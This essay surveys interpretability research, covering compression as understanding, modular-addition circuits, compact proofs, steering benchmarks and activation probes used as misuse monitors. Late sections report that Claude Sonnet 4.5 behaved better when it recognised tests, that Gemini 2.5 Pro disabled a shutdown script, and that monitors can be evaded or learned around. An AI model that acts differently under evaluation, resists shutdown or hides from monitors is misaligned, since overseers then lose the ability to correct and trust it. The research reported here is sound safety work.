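Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler later reduced those records to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by abbreviating recurring words and symbols. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, ask why only Kepler's version helped anyone understand the planets.

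Their question is a problem for anyone who thinks understanding is compression. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin held that "comprehension is compression", and many computer scientists agree. In 2018 the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed a version in which people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can generate useful information about it from a shorter description.

Queloz and Beckmann think that compression follows from understanding but is not the same as understanding. In their view, to understand a domain is to have a mental model of how its parts are related. Someone with such a model can predict more of the domain, and doesn't have to store separately what they can predict. For example, someone who notices the pattern in ABABABAB can write "AB four times". The stenographer who put Brahe's records into shorthand also found a pattern, but it was in his notation. The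 shorthand might work on other texts in the same notation, but we can't use it to predict where Venus will be next month, as we can with Kepler's laws. So when researchers offer a short description of a neural network, we also have to ask what it describes.

### Counting an explanation in bits

Statisticians measure compression with a sum of two lengths:

total length = L(E) + L(D | E)

Here E is the explanation, D is the data it must account for, and L is a length in bits. The second term is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation's errors.

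Suppose a network answers yes or no to every whole number from 0 to 1,023. It answers yes from 500 upwards, except for the eleven multiples of 50 in that range and two other numbers that fit no pattern. Assume that stating a condition takes 20 bits. Naming a number takes 10, because ten binary digits pick out one number in 1,024. The totals leave out the few bits needed to record how many corrections follow.

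| Explanation | Stating it | Correcting it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, just a list of all the answers | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Yes from 500 up | 30 | 130 | 160 |
| Yes from 500 up, except these 13 numbers | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Yes from 500 up, except multiples of 50 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The third explanation is never wrong, but only because it includes corrections for the cases it would otherwise get wrong. The last one is wrong about two numbers but is still the best, because it captures a regularity that the others miss.

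These totals depend on the language. Without a short phrase for "multiples of", the last explanation would lose its advantage. Shrinking the vocabulary can also lengthen explanations by more than it saves. Queloz and Beckmann point out that logicians can define "and", "or" and "if" using a single operator, written ↑, that means "not both". The dictionary then has only one entry, but "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B).

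On Queloz and Beckmann's account, people can also give extra weight to the length of the explanation itself. A physicist looking for a law may give it more weight than an ethnographer would. They think people want short explanations partly for social reasons, since experts have to show others that they understand and teachers have to pass their understanding on. These reasons apply to a research field, though not to a network in training.

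### Adding on a circle

The best-known compression of a network's workings concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 5, for example, 3 + 4 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113, then worked out its method from its weights and activations.

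The network places each number on a circle, adds the angles and reads off the answer. With p for the modulus and k for a whole number called the frequency, let w = 2πk/p. The network represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them using school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

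Take p = 5 and k = 1, so that each step around the circle is 72 degrees. The number 3 sits at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. The first formula gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, which is the cosine of 144 degrees, and 2 sits at 144 degrees. With k = 2, each step is 144 degrees and the numbers come in a different order around the circle. The scores for 3 + 4 are:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
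|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score with k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The answer 2 scores highest at both frequencies, but the wrong answers score differently at each, so adding the scores makes 2 stand out. Adding scores matters more with 113 numbers, where the best wrong answer scores 0.998 at any single frequency. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies.

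A sum of five such cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores. The researchers also replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output did serious damage. The loss fell by 70% when they removed nearly everything else, so the parts the explanation omits were, on balance, making the network slightly worse.

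"It adds modulo 113" is a shorter description than the circle account, and it gives every answer correctly. It compresses the answers very well, since writing out all 12,769 of them would take about 87,000 bits. But it would be equally true of a network that had memorised the table, so it doesn't explain how this network produces its answers. The circle account compresses the mechanism, reducing more than 200,000 weights to a few formulas and five frequencies.

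It also helped explain grokking, although it was not built to do so. In grokking, networks trained on part of the addition table first memorise those sums, then much later become accurate on the rest quite suddenly. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the circular method began developing after about 1,400 passes through the data, although accuracy on new sums jumped only at around 10,000. They still could not predict when the jump would come. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) has since found the same trigonometry in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures.

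### A different algorithm for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used another method. They called the method above the Clock. In the alternative, the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle, and the answer depends on which slice the midpoint falls in. The scores become

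|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Modulo 5, both 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 equal 2. With k = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, while the Pizza gives it 0.81 for 3 + 4 and 0.31 for 0 + 2. When two numbers are almost opposite each other, their midpoint is near the centre and its direction is hard to read. One network that used the Pizza got only 33% of sums right when the researchers left it one circle, but 91% when they left it three.

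The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in that network's scores on a single circle, while the Clock formula accounted for 75%. Someone who had never thought of the Pizza might have considered 75% good enough and attributed the rest to noise, but an explanation that leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained can be wrong about the algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues could switch networks from one method to the other by varying how much attention the networks could use. The two methods together covered only a minority of networks. Of the transformers they trained, 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

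*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhong and colleagues. One shared description plus a short note on each variant may be shorter than several separate descriptions, but predicting the scores for 0 + 2 still requires the note. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists as an open question whether researchers should expect a unique mechanistic description or accept several.

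How short an explanation can be depends on how the numbers are described. Networks learn to multiply modulo a prime, but researchers who looked for frequencies found that these networks seemed to use all of them at once, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the researchers had used the wrong frequencies. Modulo 5, every number except 0 is a power of 2, because 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³. To multiply 3 by 4, one can add their exponents, 3 and 2, wrap the total around at 4 to get 1, and read off 2¹ = 2. When the numbers are described by their exponents, only a few frequencies are needed again, and the same weights have a much shorter explanation, which is that the network is doing addition on a circle.

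### Proofs as a test of explanations

The faithfulness scores in the previous section depended on what researchers put in place of the parts they removed. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) avoids that choice by using an explanation of a network to try to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, the proof has to assume that this part behaves as badly as possible. A good explanation should therefore allow a short proof that still guarantees an accuracy close to the true one.

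Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation of how the network does this is simple. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number smaller by one, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers in the input hardly matters.

Anyone can run all 16.8 million inputs and prove the network's accuracy without understanding it. Knowing the network's structure saves most of that work. Gross and colleagues showed that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four. Using more of the explanation saves more work but weakens the guarantee.

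| What the proof relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, every input is run | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into three pathways | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The detailed explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates of combined effects | 2 million | 34.9% |

The weaker guarantees reflect how much of the network's accuracy the explanation fails to account for, not a less accurate network. Attention in these networks depends almost entirely on the size of each number, and the shortest proofs ignore the small part that depends on anything else. In networks where that part was smaller, proofs of the same length tended to guarantee more accuracy. The relationship was loose, but it suggests that the guarantee measures how faithful the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests accuracy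 and simplicity together.

The proofs taught Gross and colleagues nothing fundamentally new about the networks. In another case, though, a proof helped to settle a dispute.

### Three explanations of shuffling

Addition and shuffling are both what mathematicians call group operations. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing two shuffles in a row always has the same result as one of those 120. Several teams trained networks to identify that single shuffle when given the two.

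In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda extended the circle explanation to such groups. A matrix can represent a shuffle much as an angle represents a number, and multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. They proposed that the network multiplies these matrices and picks the shuffle whose matrix matches the product.

Later that year, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on the same kind of task and described a different method. In their account, neurons respond to sets of shuffles that share a property, such as moving the top card to third place. If the first shuffle does that and the second moves the third card to the bottom, the combined shuffle moves the top card to the bottom. Only 24 of the 120 possible shuffles do that, and a few more facts of this kind identify the answer. They said they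 had completely reverse engineered the networks, and that some of their evidence conflicted with the matrix account.

In 2024 Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues found structure in the networks that was missing from both earlier accounts. They proposed an explanation that accounted for both sets of observations and turned it into a proof. For 45% of the networks they had trained on five-card shuffles, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and took about a third as long as checking every input. They could not derive any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

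This is unusually clear evidence of growth because the task stayed the same and the newest explanation passed a test that earlier ones failed, even though those also had supporting experiments. But the success is modest. More than half the networks did not get the 95% guarantee, and a threefold reduction is small when there are only 14,400 inputs to check.

### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues also found why such proofs are hard to extend to larger networks. Every approximation leaves a small error. If a hundred errors of size 1 point in random directions, they typically add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show why they partly cancel. The problem gets worse as errors pass through one matrix after another. When the researchers approximated each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger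 than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation, or none a person could follow, for why the errors stay small.

The Alignment Research Center, which funded that work, now accepts good estimates in place of guarantees. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, x), where x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One could estimate its average output by running it on 100 random inputs, and would typically be off by about 0.06. One could instead calculate the average, 1/√(2π) or about 0.399, without running the neuron.

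In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use the weights of a whole MLP, a plain stack of layers, to estimate its average output. They start from the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it, tracking averages, correlations and sometimes finer details. In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same amount of computing. With four hidden layers the factor was between 10 and 100, and with eight the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

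The method is especially good at estimating rare events. Using as much compute as it takes to draw about 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Such an event would probably not appear even once in 5,700 samples.

But these networks were untrained, with random weights. The calculation works because random weights lack the structure that would make its approximations inaccurate, and training creates that structure. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. So they have a promising way to handle noise that the proofs could not handle, but they have not yet explained anything a network has learned.

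In 2025, the centre's researchers conjectured that reasoning from a network's weights can always match or beat any other way of estimating its behaviour, if we also know how training produced those weights. If so, we could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. Even if the conjecture is false, sampling a network's behaviour is a useful baseline for explanations because it requires no understanding of the network.

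### Networks trained to have short explanations

In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on computer code while forcing almost all of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary models with the same loss.

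In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks and another tells single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the researchers, compares such circuits with the indirect-object circuit from 2022. That circuit had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, and it left out the feed-forward blocks. The new ones explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also passed a slightly stricter test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text rather than over similar prompts.

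The comparison is not quite fair, as the post acknowledges, because the older circuit came from an existing model and the new ones come from models built to be simple. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and neurons picked at random from them are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Gao's team has shown that training can produce networks with short explanations. Showing that researchers have become better at finding short explanations would require a shorter account of GPT-2's circuit that is at least as faithful as the existing one.

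### A common scale for explanations

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) want to use description length to compare explanations in general. They treat the network as the data, so L(E) measures an explanation's complexity and L(D | E) measures what it gets wrong. They look for the least complex explanation that meets a minimum level of faithfulness, so being short cannot make up for too many errors, as it could in the yes-or-no example. The explanation must also match the network part by part, which rules out "it adds modulo 113" as an account of the mechanism.

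An explanation's complexity is the number of bits needed to describe a network's parts and their connections, plus the number needed to tell a person what the parts mean. Suppose a new way of dividing up a network saves 500 bits on the description, but needs 700 more bits to tell a person what the parts mean because they are unfamiliar. The explanation is then 200 bits longer, even though a computer would need less space to store the parts.

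The length of a written description of the parts is fairly easy to calculate. How much further explanation they need depends on the audience, and nobody has a good way to measure it. Gauderis and colleagues prove that shortening the written description also shortens the whole explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to whatever people find easier to understand. The result is correct but not much help in practice, because choosing such a code requires knowing what people find easy. So far, the proposal makes clear what researchers would have to measure, but not how to measure it.

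### What if the true explanation is long?

Nobody can compress a telephone directory very far, because knowing one entry is almost no help in predicting the next. Large language models have learned many similarly unrelated facts, such as birthdays and street names. If a model has stored a million unrelated facts of 20 bits each, a complete account of its answers needs about 20 million bits, enough to fill several novels. The way it stores and retrieves those facts might still have a short explanation. Kepler's laws are similarly short, but astronomers still need a few separate numbers for each planet's orbit.

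A reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that no detail of a model is safe to ignore, because answering even one question about it with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere that could change the answer. GPT-2's backup heads, which took over when researchers removed the name movers, are an example of such structure. The commenter doubts that settling for strong but inconclusive arguments would still count as ambitious interpretability. The post itself acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible, and says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures its author can think of.

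Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into simple pieces, whose number grows only moderately with the size of the problem. There could still be a billion pieces, too many for anyone to read. For explanations short enough for people to read, they rely on the conjecture that people can understand most of a capable network's important behaviour, which is a weaker form of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory optimism. If the conjecture is false for some network, they expect the search for a shorter explanation to fail, so researchers can find out by trying.

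Queloz and Beckmann expect ordinary training to produce accurate models that nobody can summarise, because it rewards a network for predicting well and hardly at all for being easy to explain. Forcing most weights to zero adds some pressure towards being easy to explain. Small size alone does not guarantee that anybody will find a short explanation. *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, presented networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted.

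## Engineering use: whether the knowledge builds better systems

A short, accurate explanation of a network may still be useless to the people who build networks. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability by its actionability, the extent to which its findings lead people to decisions outside interpretability research that they would not have made otherwise. A finding does not qualify if engineers build something without using it and cite it afterwards.

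Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely researchers specify what someone should do, so a suggestion that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low and exact instructions score high. Validation is how well researchers have tested whether doing it helps. Orgad and colleagues rate knowledge editing high on both, even though the success of ROME's edits did not confirm where a model stores facts.

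Their checklist asks researchers to name the problem they want to solve and the people who could act on the answer. Researchers should then propose a specific action and, if possible, try it themselves on large models and realistic data. A method should beat standard alternatives, work across models and random starts, and leave the network's other abilities intact. They complain that researchers too often compare interpretability methods only with each other. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who objected that they were not actionable enough.

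Orgad and colleagues also list successes. One team estimated how each demonstration in a robot's training data affected its behaviour, dropped the harmful ones and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the data. Another extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Interpretability also influenced Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Researchers had found attention heads that continue repeated patterns in text. Mamba's predecessors lacked this ability, and Mamba's designers used the task to test their new architecture. We can't know whether they would have built Mamba without that research.

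### Steering a model or just asking it

Suppose someone wants a chatbot to bring baseball into every answer. They can ask it to, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples. They can also steer it, by adding a direction associated with baseball to its activations while it writes. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these approaches on 500 concepts in two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is

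score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it is zero if any of the three grades is zero. A poem about baseball with some clumsy lines might get 2, 2 and 1, which makes 1.5. A page that only repeats the word "baseball" might get 2, 0 and 0, which makes 0.

The benchmark also tests how well a method detects a concept in a text, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over two layers of each model.

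| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
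| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

Prompting was by far the best steering method. The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting a concept but one of the worst for making the model write about it, so a direction can carry information about a concept without controlling whether the model writes about it. Detection was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words, without using the network's internals, scored 0.914.

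Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the labels of the sparse autoencoders' own features, which should have given the autoencoders an advantage. But a language model had written those labels, and they are often wrong, as are GPT-4's explanations of neurons. Choosing features with labelled examples instead fixed most of the problem with detection but did not help with steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better steering from the same family of autoencoders. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched features to the tags users had given them. For each site they kept up to 50 of the best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each one. On several sites, the features steered the 9-billion-parameter model about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*.

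That corrects the earlier result, but by less than it first appears. The LoRA score comes from *AxBench*'s concepts, and the new concepts may be easier, since prompting also did better on them. Prompting still came out ahead. The method also requires labelled data, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it for checking what a feature means rather than for use in products.

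### Google DeepMind tries its own tool

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they were useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues there reported testing them on the practical problem of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained detectors on harmful and harmless requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They then tested the detectors on requests and jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

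They had predicted that a detector built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar cases better than an ordinary probe, which can use every number in a layer and so has more opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Instead, a linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar cases, on the same scale as the detection scores above. Detectors that used a single feature could not even fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar requests, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

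Smith and colleagues could not explain the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may be a combination that the autoencoders failed to learn. The autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations certainly lost some information, because probes trained on them did worse than probes trained on the original activations. A failed practical test can show that a tool isn't ready without showing what is wrong with it.

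The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training any of the final detectors, so the autoencoders contributed to the excellent score of the linear probe that outperformed them. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found flaws of this kind with simpler methods too. *AxBench* and other studies had also reported disappointing results, and the DeepMind team cut back its work on improving sparse autoencoders. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes more generally that without measurable gains on a useful task, it is unclear whether researchers are getting better at understanding models.

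### Probes in working products

Smith and colleagues also suggested that companies could use linear probes as cheap monitors, and within a year Google was doing so. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes research behind probes that now look for misuse in public versions of Gemini. Its experiments concern requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model read every request might double a company's costs. A probe is far cheaper because it reads activations that the original model computes anyway.

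The main difficulty was long prompts. Suppose a probe gives each of ten harmful tokens a score of 5 and every harmless token a score of −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is 2, which looks harmful. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same ten bring the average to only −0.99, which looks harmless. Taking the highest score instead of the average gives 5 in both cases. Designs based on this idea worked better on long prompts, even though the probes were trained only on short ones.

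The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system that sent Flash the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The new techniques did not help much against attackers who keep adapting their prompts to get past the monitor.

The AI developers Anthropic and Reflection AI reported similar gains in 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 that resisted attacks nearly as well as separate language models trained as filters. Combining the probe with such a filter worked better still, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two filters. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, 10% get past both when they miss the same attacks, but only 1% do when their misses are unrelated.

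*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reflection AI probe with about 350,000 parameters that monitors a model with 501 billion. When set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless material, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. The probe had trained on over a million labelled passages, which may account for part of its lead. In a replay of recorded attacks, the probe reduced the share that succeeded from 8.27% to 0.56%, if an attack counts as blocked when the probe flags it by the end of the model's response. The probe slowed the model by 0.6% when it ran on one additional processor.

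These are the clearest engineering successes from work on networks' internals, but they required little understanding of how those internals work. The engineers knew that activations contain easily readable information about harmful requests, but they didn't need to know how the network computes or uses that information. Much of the improvement came from search. Kramár and colleagues trained many copies of each probe from different random starts, kept the best, and had an AI system look for better designs.

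### Settings that carry over to larger models

Theory has contributed more directly to the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training. The most important is the learning rate, the step size η in gradient descent. The best learning rate for a small model is usually too large for a big one, and training a huge model dozens of times to find the right value is too expensive.

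In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI worked out how to adjust such settings from the mathematics of very wide networks. Take a neuron with n inputs, each of size about 1. Adam, a popular version of gradient descent, changes every weight by roughly η at each step. On the current example these changes mostly push the neuron's total in the same direction, so they add up:

change in total ≈ n·η

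At a learning rate of 0.004, the total changes by about 1 with 256 inputs and by about 16 with 4,096 inputs, which can wreck training. Dividing the learning rate by 16 brings the larger change back to about 1. The random starting weights partly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, and they have to shrink by a factor of 4 instead of 16.

With rules like these for every layer, the team tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training. They also tuned a model with 13 million parameters and used its settings for BERT-large, which has 350 million. This also beat the published BERT-large results, and the whole search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. In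 2023 the chip company Cerebras trained some of its open language models with and without the rules, and the loss was about 0.4% lower with them.

The theory seems to have helped engineers, since they could apply the derived rules to models that nobody had trained yet, but later work has cast doubt on the derivation. In 2024 Katie Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters, and found that other ways of scaling the settings also carry over to larger models, including one that did better than Yang's. In 2025 Atli Kosson and colleagues found that, in realistic training, the assumption that the changes push in the same direction holds only briefly at the start. They concluded that the changes then stay at the right size mainly because of weight decay, a routine step that keeps shrinking the weights. Yang's theory identified the right quantity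 to hold steady, but its explanation of what keeps it steady seems to be wrong for most of a training run.

### Useful methods with wrong explanations

Something similar had already happened with batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced at Google in 2015. It rescales a neuron's activations over a batch of training examples:

new x = (x − mean) / standard deviation

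Batch normalisation rescales a layer's activations across a batch of examples, so activations of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in earlier layers adds 10 to all four, the rescaled values stay the same. Ioffe and Szegedy thought networks trained slowly because each layer had to keep adjusting to changes in the layers before it, and that their method helped by reducing those changes. With it, an image classifier matched its previous accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps, and the method soon became standard.

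In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation by adding random noise after the rescaling, with an average and spread that changed at every step. This made the later layers' inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalisation, but the network still trained almost as well as with the ordinary method, and better than without it. Engineers had been using batch normalisation successfully for three years, even though the explanation for it failed this first direct test. Santurkar's team proposed that the method makes the loss smoother, so the slope at one point is a better guide to the slope one step away.

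Biderman and colleagues point out that other technologies also worked before anyone could explain them, and note that a full theory of flight came after the Wright brothers' work. Early aircraft builders adjusted wings by trial and error. The Wrights did better by measuring lift and drag in a wind tunnel. They had some understanding in Woodward's sense, since they could use their tables to predict how lift would change if they changed a wing. But they could not explain why it would change, and an explanation would have helped them with wings unlike any they had measured.

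People who don't know why a method works can break it without realizing, as the British navy did with a scurvy cure that had worked for decades. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind found that oranges and lemons cured scurvy, and the navy later made lemon juice a standard ration. Nobody knew about vitamin C, and many doctors credited the acid. In the 1860s the navy switched to limes, which are just as acidic but contain much less of the vitamin, and scurvy returned on an Arctic expedition in 1875.

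Understanding can also come without any practical use. Researchers can explain almost everything about the small network that adds modulo 113 by representing numbers as points on a circle. The network isn't useful for addition, since an ordinary computer does the same sum with a couple of instructions, but explaining it taught researchers something about how networks learn. If engineering use were the only measure, that work would not count as progress.

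### The pragmatic and the ambitious programme

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. They try the simplest method first, even if it doesn't look inside the network.

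The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of prompts to make a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple direction. The subtraction may have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, and the DeepMind team agrees that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty.

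The team's best argument is that researchers easily fool themselves. For much of 2024, the team improved how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, but couldn't say what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be. They learned more from trying to detect harmful requests. They want to judge attempts at complete reverse-engineering by results on tasks too.

Leo Gao defends such attempts in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares today's methods to finding a bug by printing a few of a program's values at a time, where each experiment gives only a hint, which can mislead. A debugger, which lets a programmer watch the program run, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that future models will differ from current ones, and that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. The navy's limes are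 a good example of this problem. A commenter on his post adds that training a model to satisfy a monitor may teach it to hide what the monitor is meant to detect.

Gao defines progress as explanations passing increasingly strict tests. For instance, researchers could replace a network's activations with values predicted from their explanations and check that the network still works. But it is hard to know how strict the tests need to be. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one speaker estimates that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. The missing 2% might be what made GPT-4 worth worrying about. The other speaker replies that the two models differ mostly in a few crucial places, and that explaining an important part of a behaviour can be useful even if the rest remains unexplained.

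The two programmes are more alike than you would expect from their names. The DeepMind team accepts making a correct prediction as a proxy task, such as predicting that a small change to a prompt will stop a model from misbehaving. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had been disabling a script that would shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over its other work, it always complied. They improved their understanding and tested it without examining the model's activations.

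*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that keeping two scores, one for understanding and one for results, won't work in practice. Research on a network's internals is slower and more expensive than prompting the network. If both have to beat the same baselines, only research that beats them will survive, whether or not it explains anything. The history of probes gives this some support, since they beat the alternatives on cost and accuracy without anyone having to explain how the network recognises a harmful request. But a company that needs to stop cyberattacks this year has good reason to choose the probe.

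The programmes differ most in their timelines for practical results. The DeepMind team wants such results within about ten years, and it aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction shows promise. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had invented them. That is a good reason not to demand practical results early, but a weaker reason to do without tests, because Newton's theory could be tested without engineering applications. Edmond Halley used it to forecast that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and an amateur astronomer spotted the comet on Christmas night that year.

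## Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody knows the right answer to how a network works, so researchers can't check their explanations against it. They can instead test their methods on systems that people already understand, and on systems with nothing to find. If a method misses a mechanism that someone built in, or reports one in a set of random numbers, there is little reason to trust its findings elsewhere.

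### Neuroscience on a microchip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped all 3,510 transistors and their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

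Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a circuit that can add them. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Good methods should lead towards a description like this.

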